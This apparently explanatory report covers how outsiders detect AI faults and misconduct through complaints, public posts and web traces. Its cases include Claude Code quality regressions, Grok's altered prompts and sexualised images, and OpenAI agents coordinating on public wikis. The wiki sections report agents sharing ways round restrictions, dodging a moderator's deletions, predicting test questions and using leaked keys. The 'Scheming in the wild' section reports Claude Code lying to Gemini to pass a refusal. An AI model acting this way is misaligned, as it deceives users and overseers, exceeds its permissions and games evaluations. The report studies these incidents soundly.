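A programmer who edits a file without reading it is more likely to break the surrounding code or duplicate existing code, and the analysis reports both problems. It also reports that the model rewrote a whole file, instead of editing part of it, in 10.0% of changes, up from 4.9%. None of these measures directly shows whether the finished code worked, but several moved in the same direction.

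The users' work had changed as well. They ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and between five and more than ten, across ten projects, in early March. The number of requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. If one agent reads the code and another edits it, the logs could show more edits without reading even though the model behaves as before.

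The baseline was also small and unstable. The 72 unread edits in the first period were 6.2% of the total, so the period contained about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the third. Within this "good" period, reads per edit fell by about 70%, from 21.8 in the week of January 26 to 6.3 the week after. That drop is as large as the one reported between the good and degraded periods.

Vanik's script to stop Claude from ending its work early or blaming errors on someone else intervened 173 times after March 8 and never before. This is one of the most striking numbers, but also the least reliable. Vanik wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script did not exist yet. The totals are also inconsistent, as they are elsewhere in the analysis. The five categories of intervention add up to 149, while the daily counts, which cover only some of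 the projects, add up to 176.

The analysis attributed the decline to shorter reasoning. Claude Code had gradually stopped showing users the model's reasoning in early March, but each block of reasoning still carried a signature, a string of characters. In 7,146 earlier cases, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the reasoning text. The analysis used the signatures to estimate that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month.

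Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He pointed instead to Anthropic's introduction of adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 on February 9, and to its lowering of the default effort setting to medium on March 3. The users were therefore probably right that the model was reasoning less, but wrong to connect this with the hidden text. Cherny also suggested that the missing text had misled the analysis, but this does not explain the signature estimates, which don't depend on the text.

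### What Anthropic's April postmortem confirmed

On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code used medium effort by default instead of high. (Cherny had dated this change to March 3.)
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear it once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, Claude Code cleared it again at every later turn, and the model lost track of why it was doing things.
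- From April 16 to 20, a new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. In one of Anthropic's broader tests, this lowered performance by 3%.

The explanation confirms that Claude Code had become worse, and it makes the forgetful behaviour and odd tool choices much easier to understand. But it does not account for all of the decline in the logs. The third change came after the analysis ended, and the second affected only the last week analysed. The first, a lower effort setting, fits the worse results in March, but reads per edit had already fallen from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, before any of the three changes.

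Adaptive thinking fits that earlier date better. The postmortem doesn't list it as a cause, although Cherny had found signs of a problem with it in five transcripts a user had submitted. All the requests used high effort, but Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts. The switch to Opus 4.6 is another possibility, because a new model may read fewer files before editing even if nothing is wrong with it. The analysis did not separate its results by model.

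Many users suspected that Anthropic had secretly replaced the model with a weaker one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded from the postmortem that the complaints had a real basis, but the faults were in the harness, not the models. Anthropic reported that its API was unaffected. The session logs are not evidence of swapped weights, because a change in effort, memory or system prompt can alter the same measures. To separate the causes, an observer would have had to run the same tasks directly through the API with fixed settings.

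MarginLab's test would have had trouble detecting at least two of the three changes. A benchmark that starts a new session for each task never resumes a session after an hour's break, so it would not trigger the memory bug. Willison, by contrast, had 11 open sessions that had been idle for at least an hour. If the 3% drop from the new system prompt means three percentage points, a test with a 55% pass rate would need about 1,060 runs to detect it. That would take about three weeks at 50 tasks a day, and Anthropic withdrew the prompt after four days.

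Anthropic also had trouble identifying the problems. Its first tests did not reproduce them, and two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from its engineers. InfoQ (2026) notes that employees were using different builds of Claude Code from the public. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March. LeadDev quotes a software executive who counted roughly seven weeks between the first change and the postmortem.

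### Complaints as a sensor

Complaints cost an observer almost nothing to collect and cover situations that no benchmark designer thought of, such as resumed sessions or Thai characters in an English answer. In April 2025, August 2025 and March 2026, users noticed real faults that the companies' tests had missed. Anthropic said the 2026 fixes were possible because people had submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

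These successes can't be used to estimate how often complaints are false alarms. They became well known because the complaints turned out to be justified, and companies seldom publish a postmortem when they find nothing wrong. Anthropic found the early reports in March hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

Chance produces many sincere complaints. A commenter in the January discussion on Hacker News asked what would happen if every prompt had a 2% chance of going badly wrong. A user who sends 50 prompts a day would average one serious failure a day, but would have four or more on about 1.8% of days. Among 100,000 such users, roughly 1,800 would have four or more failures on any given day, even if the model never changed. If they all posted about it, readers might mistake their posts for independent evidence of a decline.

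Users' expectations also change. Someone impressed by a new model may give it harder work a month later and blame the model when it fails. Others in the discussion rejected this explanation, saying Claude was failing at routine tasks it had handled before. Repeating an old task several times from the same starting files would be a better test than relying on memory.

Vanik's logs don't support the common complaint that Claude gets worse during American working hours. One commenter put the bad period at 1 p.m. to 8 or 9 p.m. Eastern time. In the logs after March 8, estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter outside Pacific working hours than during them. The hourly figures were very uneven and came from one group's work, so they don't establish that Claude gets worse outside working hours either. Anthropic denies reducing quality according to demand or time of day.

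Publicity makes the number of complaints harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, while the company's subscription plans and business pricing were also causing controversy. After a widely shared accusation, more people look for faults, and some may be angry mainly about the price. Reports from before the publicity are better evidence, especially if they include the product version, the settings and a transcript. They can also help testers improve a benchmark. For example, reports of forgetfulness after a break would justify adding a resumed session to a benchmark that had only used new ones.

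## Public posts as evidence of altered instructions, misuse and scheming

Most complaints about chatbots describe conversations that other people can't read. Grok is an exception because X users can tag it in a thread to ask a question or request a picture, and both the request and the reply are public. Outsiders have used these threads to spot altered instructions within hours and to estimate how many abusive images Grok made. Conversations with other systems are mostly private, but users post screenshots, which researchers have searched for cases of agents deceiving or disobeying.

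### Grok's altered instructions in 2025

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning behind its answer, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns both X and xAI. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction, blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone, and said the company had removed it once users pointed it out. A user's post about the instruction and Babuschkin's reply, both reproduced by Latin Times (2025), date from February 23. Neither says when the instruction was added, so it is unknown how long it was in place before users found it.

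In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers, in answers about baseball, animals and taxes (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI said the change to Grok happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 (quoted in 404 Media, 2025, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*). Users noticed that afternoon (CNBC, 2025, *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'*), roughly 6 to 15 hours later, depending on the time zone. Grok gave CNBC similar replies on several accounts, so the cause was not one user's settings or a doctored screenshot.

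xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

The published prompt gave outsiders some warning of the next incident. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. The Verge wrote about it on July 7. By the next morning, users were accusing Grok of a shift to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Later on July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*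 (2025) linked this to the new line, which xAI removed the same day.

xAI later gave a different cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions. The company experimented with removing instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and none was the line that reporters had found. xAI also published the new system prompt.

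The public record supports the timing in this account. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours, which would have ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on July 8, and Czopek dates Grok's first retraction to around then. But we can't tell from the posts which instruction was responsible, and the published line may have contributed too. NPR found that neo-Nazi accounts had also goaded Grok into some of its worst replies, although others came without such prompting.

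Grok's explanations of its own behaviour are poor evidence. When CNBC asked on May 14, Grok answered that it appeared to have been instructed to discuss "white genocide". The reply cited X posts and news reports about its strange answers, so Grok may only have been repeating what people had already concluded. By the next morning it was answering that no one had programmed it to endorse such ideas.

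Old posts can also influence new answers. In mid-July, xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) found xAI's correction on GitHub, an added line requiring answers to "stem from your independent analysis". Without xAI's explanation, an observer could have thought the name reappeared because the old instructions had returned.

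All three incidents were easy to recognise once someone saw them. Gradual changes are harder to notice, but published prompts make it possible to look for them afterwards. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, with system prompts from different dates, and found that xAI had pushed the answers to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This method can recover a baseline that nobody recorded at the time, but only for changes made in the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, even though xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed.

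### Counting Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025, xAI let Grok edit images on X. Users could reply to a stranger's photo with a request, and Grok would post the edited image in the thread. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Requests surged after December 31, when Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

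Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual:

- Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images and 50,000 requests without filtering them by content.
- Conger and colleagues got the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.
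- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images and used AI to help classify them.
- Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok after X had tightened its rules, and examined the roughly 50,000 in which it had made an image.

| Count | Period (2025–26) | What it counted | Share |
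|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec 25–Jan 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | Dec 29–Jan 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan 1–7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | Jan 13–14 | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Feb 19–Mar 27 | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

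CCDH multiplied the share of sexual images in its sample by the total number of images. With $x$ sexual images in a sample of $n$, and $N$ images in all, the estimate is

$$\hat N_{\text{sexual}}=N\,\frac{x}{n}$$

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualized. Scaled up to the total of about 4.6 million images, that gives 3.0 million, with a random sampling error of only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is about 23,000. It is less precise because it rests on 101 images, and its 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

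These ranges don't account for mistakes in judging the images, which could matter much more. Apparent age is hard to judge from a picture, and CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group cautioned that it had not looked at the requests or original photos or determined whether anyone had consented, so its total can't be read as 3 million cases of abuse. The New York Times' estimate was lower, at 1.8 million, partly because it counted only sexualised images of women and chose a conservative figure. The researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, similar in scale to the Times'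 average of 200,000.

X restricted image requests to paying users on January 8 and 9, and a few days later announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The two AI Forensics samples are the best evidence that the share of such images fell, because they used the same measure before and after the restrictions. Fontana and colleagues found 3%, but they used a much narrower definition, so their figure can't be compared with the earlier ones. The restrictions covered only X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people could still make far more explicit images through Grok's app and website, where outsiders can't count them.

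### What public requests add

A user's request to Grok shows what they wanted, whose picture they used and whether they claimed to be the person in it, while the image shows only what Grok produced. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in its late December sample were replies to other people's posts. This suggests that most users were not editing their own photos, although a reply can also be an ordinary question.

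Fontana and colleagues examined both users' requests and the images Grok returned. They used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times, collecting about 20 recent conversations each time. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5, then flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, so the model's count alone would have been 73% too high. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person pictured, so they may have consented.

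The true share could be higher than 3%, because the reviewer saw only flagged conversations. When the researchers tested Qwen on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, it found 98.5% of the requests for intimate images, which means it missed about one. The full set had about 47,400 unflagged conversations. If one in every hundred of those contained a request that Qwen missed and Grok fulfilled, there would be about 470 more cases and the share would be 4%.

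Deleted images add uncertainty. The researchers could no longer retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, and abusive pictures are probably more likely to disappear. If all of those conversations had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%. Anyone who starts collecting late has the same problem. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that only 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible in posts on X by January 15.

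The confirmed cases came from 839 users, but the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each. Another 161 users had more than one case. Abuse continued throughout the five weeks. Many users asked for a series of small changes that would each look harmless alone. A monitor that searched requests for explicit words would miss many of these. To catch them, it would need to compare the original picture with the result.

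An increase in abusive images can mean that more people are asking for them or that the system is refusing fewer requests. An observer can use public requests to tell which, but only if they also collect the refusals. Fontana and colleagues kept only conversations in which Grok made an image, so Grok's refusal rate can't be calculated from their data. X had rejected the team's application for official research access. The accounts they used instead probably broke the platform's rules, and X could block others who try the same approach.

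### Publicly shared jailbreak prompts

People who find a way around a safeguard sometimes publish it. During the Grok episode, users of Reddit and Discord shared prompts that had produced explicit images, according to The Quint, an Indian news site. When Grok began to block these prompts, the users discussed how to change them. Templates for particular kinds of images then spread widely. Fontana and colleagues also cite an audit of 43 incidents, which identified substitute terms people used to evade Grok's safeguards.

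These discussions can explain patterns in the outputs. If many accounts suddenly send nearly identical requests, a shared template is a likely source. If forum users report that a prompt has stopped working, the provider may have changed a filter. The posts can also help an observer tell a campaign from a broken safeguard that nobody is deliberately exploiting, since both can produce the same outputs.

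A shared prompt is weaker evidence of the scale of misuse, because its author may exaggerate how well it works and thousands of people can read it without using it. Private groups leave no public trace. Grok was unusual because observers could compare the forum posts with public requests and results. With most other chatbots, an outsider may know that a prompt is circulating but not whether it is causing harm.

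### Searching screenshots for scheming

Agents that act against their users' wishes usually do so on the users' own computers. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searches for such cases in screenshots and shared conversations posted on X.

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developers or users intend. They count all "scheming-related" behaviour, which also includes misalignment without concealment and concealment without misalignment. A scheming-related incident is a unique case with clear evidence of such behaviour, which in practice means a score of at least 5 out of 9 on their scale.

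The search had four steps:

1. The researchers collected posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts remained.
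3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the posts and images and scored them. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5.
4. Software grouped posts about the same event, and the researchers checked 14 widely discussed incidents by hand. This left 698 incidents.

The 183,420 posts are therefore possible reports, and fewer than one in 200 met the threshold. Humans didn't review all 698 incidents either, but concentrated on those with the highest scores and on behaviours of particular interest.

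To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their agreed scores with those of nine models. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. If $O_{ij}$ is how often one rater gives score $i$ and the other gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance, then

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

The two experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their consensus, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. These are good results, but the measure is lenient about small errors because it counts a three-point disagreement nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. A single point matters a great deal in this study because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. If Opus had been one point too generous throughout, only 182 incidents would remain.

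The only incident to score 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used Python library. An AI agent submitted a change to the project, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later shared the system prompt, which contained no instruction to do anything like this. This is one of the best-supported cases because the blog post and Shambaugh's account were public, so the evidence doesn't depend on a screenshot.

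In another case, Claude Code asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a YouTube video, and Gemini refused. To get around this safeguard, Claude Code rewrote the request to say, falsely, that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied.

A third case is harder to interpret. For months, Grok told a user who had suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, that staff were reviewing them, and it supplied ticket numbers and deadlines. Grok had no access to such a review process. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this as strategic deception, but language models often produce plausible but false details, and Grok may not have been pursuing any goal. Its later admission doesn't settle whether it was, because models also produce false explanations of their own behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that many of the most harmful incidents, such as deleted databases,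 could be misunderstandings or mistakes.

### Testing the fivefold rise

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Statistical tests show that this was far more than day-to-day variation, but they can't identify the cause. Let $U$ be how much people use agents, $r$ the rate of scheming-related behaviour per use, and $s$ the share of cases that someone posts with enough evidence to be counted. Then

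$$\frac{N_{\text{last}}}{N_{\text{first}}}=\frac{U_{\text{last}}}{U_{\text{first}}}\times\frac{r_{\text{last}}}{r_{\text{first}}}\times\frac{s_{\text{last}}}{s_{\text{first}}}$$

If people used agents three times as much and the share of incidents that were counted rose by 60%, the count would be 4.8 times as high even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

Growing use is the most obvious alternative explanation. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that features in several of the incidents, came out during the five months, as did new Claude, GPT and Gemini models. An agent that can delete files or send emails has more opportunities than a chatbot to do something its user didn't want. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they can't estimate how likely models are to scheme because they had no figures for agent use.

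They tested whether people were simply talking more about the subject. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents grew nearly three times as fast as possible reports, so general publicity is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But both comparison groups include many complaints about ordinary chatbots, so they don't measure interest in agents specifically.

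As with complaints about quality, publicity may lead more people to look for faults and to take better screenshots. A post that would have scored 4 in October for lack of evidence might score 5 in March. The researchers merged repeated reports of the same event, so one viral story doesn't count many times, but merging doesn't correct for new reports that the story inspired. They could partly test for the effect of publicity by checking whether incidents scoring 6 or more rose as fast as those scoring 5.

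X users are also not typical of AI users. Many are programmers and AI enthusiasts, who are more likely than others to run agents and to recognise odd behaviour. Employees often can't publish their companies' transcripts. The researchers conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than they found, which is plausible, though some of the reports they counted may be mistaken. Underreporting and mistaken reports could explain the rise only if their rates changed over the five months.

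Faked screenshots are a more serious problem for individual cases than for the trend. If one report in five were fake in both the first month and the last, the totals would be too high but the ratio between the two months would still be 4.9. Fakes would explain the rise only if they had become much more common. Opus had instructions to give low scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but a convincing fake could pass. Even a genuine screenshot can leave out an earlier message in which the user asked the model to misbehave. Links to shared chatbot conversations are much harder to fake and show more of the exchange, but most coding agents don't offer them.

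The researchers say they couldn't authenticate one of their most striking examples, a screenshot in which Claude appears to hide its reasoning from a second model that summarises that reasoning for users. Such a post is a good reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't establish that the behaviour occurred.

Only a small fraction of the cases this method found were in the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports. Posts also appear within minutes, while database entries can take weeks. A sudden increase in reports about one product would therefore be worth investigating quickly, even if many turned out to be mistaken.

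### METR's collection of agent incidents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compiled a much smaller collection using access that outsiders usually lack. By June 2026, its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous.

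METR has the transcripts of its own tests, so it can check what the agent had been told and what it did, which removes most of the doubt about cropped or faked screenshots. The cases from companies also cover behaviour inside AI laboratories, which no search of X would find. Test results show less about ordinary use, though METR excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use.

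METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection. The scores depend on how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent. They are more useful for judging danger than a single score for the strength of the evidence. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

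None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is reassuring about the known cases, but an agent that erased its traces would be much less likely to appear in the collection.

The sources also depend on what companies choose to publish. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split reflects how much each company disclosed, so it can't be used to compare their models. METR warns that there may be far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. A search of public posts could find some of these without a company's cooperation if a user noticed what had happened and was free to write about it.

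## Traces that AI agents and attackers leave on other people's systems

An agent that edits a web page or fills in a form leaves a record with the website's owner. In September 2026, researchers used such records to show that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on an abandoned German wiki. These records are good evidence that a machine visited, but establishing whose machine it was usually requires more evidence.

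### What a website owner can record

Every request to a website comes with an IP address, the number the server sends its reply to. Public registers list the organisation that holds each address. If an AI company holds it, the request almost certainly came from that company's network. But many agents run on rented cloud servers. For these, the register lists only the cloud company, which doesn't tell outsiders who was renting the server. An agent running on a user's own computer has the same address as the user.

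Most requests also carry a user agent, a line of text where names such as ClaudeBot appear. Operators can put any name there, even that of another company's crawler. Some companies publish the IP addresses their crawlers use, so a website owner can check that the name and the address match. Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, has a user-agent policy, but such policies help identify only the operators who follow them.

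Timing can show that a visitor isn't human, because nobody edits pages every few seconds all night, but it can't distinguish an AI agent from a simple script. The text a visitor leaves is more informative, especially if it responds to what has just happened on the site. On a form, however, the owner sees only what the sender typed, and an invented name looks much like a real one. A wiki's edit history is more useful because it keeps a dated copy of each change, sometimes even after someone has deleted the page, and anyone can read it.

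Even when an agent openly appears under its own name, its posts don't show how much its operator steered it. Wikipedia's editors blocked one AI agent and tried to find out who was running it. The operator later told 404 Media he "might have suggested" the agent write about the experience. Gizmodo concluded that the agent had not been acting entirely on its own.

### Messages on an abandoned wiki

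DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in ten years when AI agents began to fill it with links and notes in May 2026. Seetharaman and Satter first reported this for Reuters on September 4, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Their article was based on work by Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and her colleagues Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

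The agents were apparently working on timed research questions that required them to look things up online. The researchers think that OpenAI had allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. Some old wiki software accepts edits through the kind of request that normally only fetches a page, so the restriction didn't stop the agents from writing. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives most of the following dates, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) adds the one for June 21:

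- May 11: Agents post test links on the practice page of another wiki.
- May 24: They begin posting on DseWiki.
- June 2: A moderator notices the posts and clears them away as spam.
- June 16: Activity surges, and the agents make about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- June 19: The agents work out that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order. They create backup copies with names that begin with "ZZZ".
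- June 21: Someone using OpenAI's own network in San Francisco visits the wiki.
- June 22: The edits stop.
- July 1–2: There is one more burst of edits, on a different topic.

During the busiest week, the agents averaged about one edit every 47 seconds, day and night. They shared answers and sources, and some tried to predict the next questions by working out how the test generated them. They also exchanged ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and kept "heartbeat" pages to help them judge when their sessions were about to end. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that some posts discussed attacking the wiki itself and impersonating its moderators. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the tampering amounted to a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed.

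Published counts of the posts range from 15,000 to 18,000, partly because they cover different sites. According to SiliconANGLE, the researchers found roughly 18,000 posts, about 17,000 of them on DseWiki. The posts carried more than 3,700 names. Reports of thousands of agents are based on this count of names, but the number of agents could differ, because an agent could have used several names or shared one with other agents.

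The moderator noticed the spam on DseWiki nine days after the first post, which is quick for a site that hardly anyone used. But the moderator could delete the posts without knowing who sent them, and three months passed before anyone publicly connected them with OpenAI.

Von Arx and her colleagues found the wiki in late August by searching for places where agents might have written. According to Willison, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of software would accept writing through ordinary page requests. Its list included early wikis, and after a follow-up question it named the software family that DseWiki uses. The researchers then rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, without which the moderator's cleanup would have destroyed much of the evidence.

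### How the researchers linked the posts to OpenAI

Before OpenAI commented, the researchers had several pieces of evidence that the agents belonged to the company. Each could have another explanation:

| Evidence | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| About half the names suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Anyone can choose such a name |
| 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses | Azure has many other customers |
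| The agents were very fast and worked on questions typical of AI tests | Other companies run similar tests |
| OpenAI staff appear to have visited the wiki repeatedly from June 21 | They could have been investigating a customer or an impostor |
| The edits stopped the day after the first visit | OpenAI could have cut off a customer's access |

The Azure addresses look like overwhelming evidence because there are so many of them, but they add much less than the number suggests. With $E$ as a piece of evidence, the odds that OpenAI ran the agents change as follows:

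$$\frac{P(\text{OpenAI}\mid E)}{P(\text{other}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{OpenAI})}{P(\text{other})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{OpenAI})}{P(E\mid\text{other})}$$

If OpenAI would certainly have used Azure for such agents, and one in four other operators would have, then the Azure addresses multiply the odds that OpenAI ran the agents by four. Seeing 17,000 edits instead of 17 would hardly change this, because an operator chooses a cloud service once and all its agents use it.

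The names were probably not a hoaxer's invention, because a hoaxer would have had little reason to post thousands of technical notes on a wiki that nobody read. A more serious possibility was that an outside customer had built the agents with OpenAI's models. Such agents might also have used OpenAI's name and run on Azure, and OpenAI could have stopped them by closing the customer's account. The visits from OpenAI's network made the company's involvement very likely, but they didn't rule out an outside customer.

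Ars Technica reports that the researchers described some of their conclusions, including the link to OpenAI, as educated guesses. The researchers could read what the agents posted, but could not see the agents' instructions or most of what the agents did between posts.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI told Reuters that it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen. It also denied an allegation by four people familiar with the matter that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. A day later, on September 5, it confirmed the agents were its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reports that the company also promised to publish rules for disclosing such events. It released its first six reports under those rules later that month, according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more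 incidents of agents going rogue*.

OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as a research matter, not as a security breach like the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company didn't say when it had learned of the posts. Reuters' sources said officials had known for weeks. If the June 21 visits came from employees looking into the posts, somebody at the company knew of them about 11 weeks before the story appeared.

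The confirmation established who ran the agents on DseWiki, but not why the agents chose that wiki. Willison suggests that training may have reinforced the habit of using it, so that new agents could find it from the start. OpenAI had not confirmed this when he wrote.

### The search for other sites

Within hours of the first report, volunteers began to find similar posts elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the published data to his AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Others searched for the same strings of data or obscure questions, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa.

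Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed findings from six investigators or groups. One researcher counted 18 new sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and a third investigator found traces of the agents on at least ten. Reuters couldn't verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up for high school students, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and two universities' link-shortening services.

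One of the most detailed records came from the public statistics page of Vanderbilt University's link shortener. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents requested one campus news link tens of thousands of times. The requests contained somebody's access key and queries for FBI crime data, all of which the page displayed. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that agents had collected keys that people had carelessly left online and used them to download crime statistics. The data was public, so the agents had got around a restriction on automated access but hadn't broken into a private database.

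Among these finds, a long, unusual string that appears on two sites in the same week is strong evidence of a common source. A similar username or question is much weaker evidence, particularly in a search of the whole web. If one old site in 10,000 contained a similar phrase by chance, a search of 100,000 old sites would produce about ten false matches. After September 4 anyone could have copied the agents' style, so only posts from before then are good evidence.

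Axios reports that most finds were small and that the volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki at that point. It told Reuters that it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had found nothing else as severe or large as the Hugging Face breach.

### Wikimedia's investigation

Volunteers can search only what a site makes public, but Wikimedia could also check its own records, and it began doing so after the reports about OpenAI's agents. Its findings, published on October 5, include several kinds of activity that nobody had found by searching for messages. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that agents attempted edits to Wikipedia that never appeared on the site. Some of these edits were apparently meant to make a citation tool fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to use Wikimedia's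 note-taking service in the same way.

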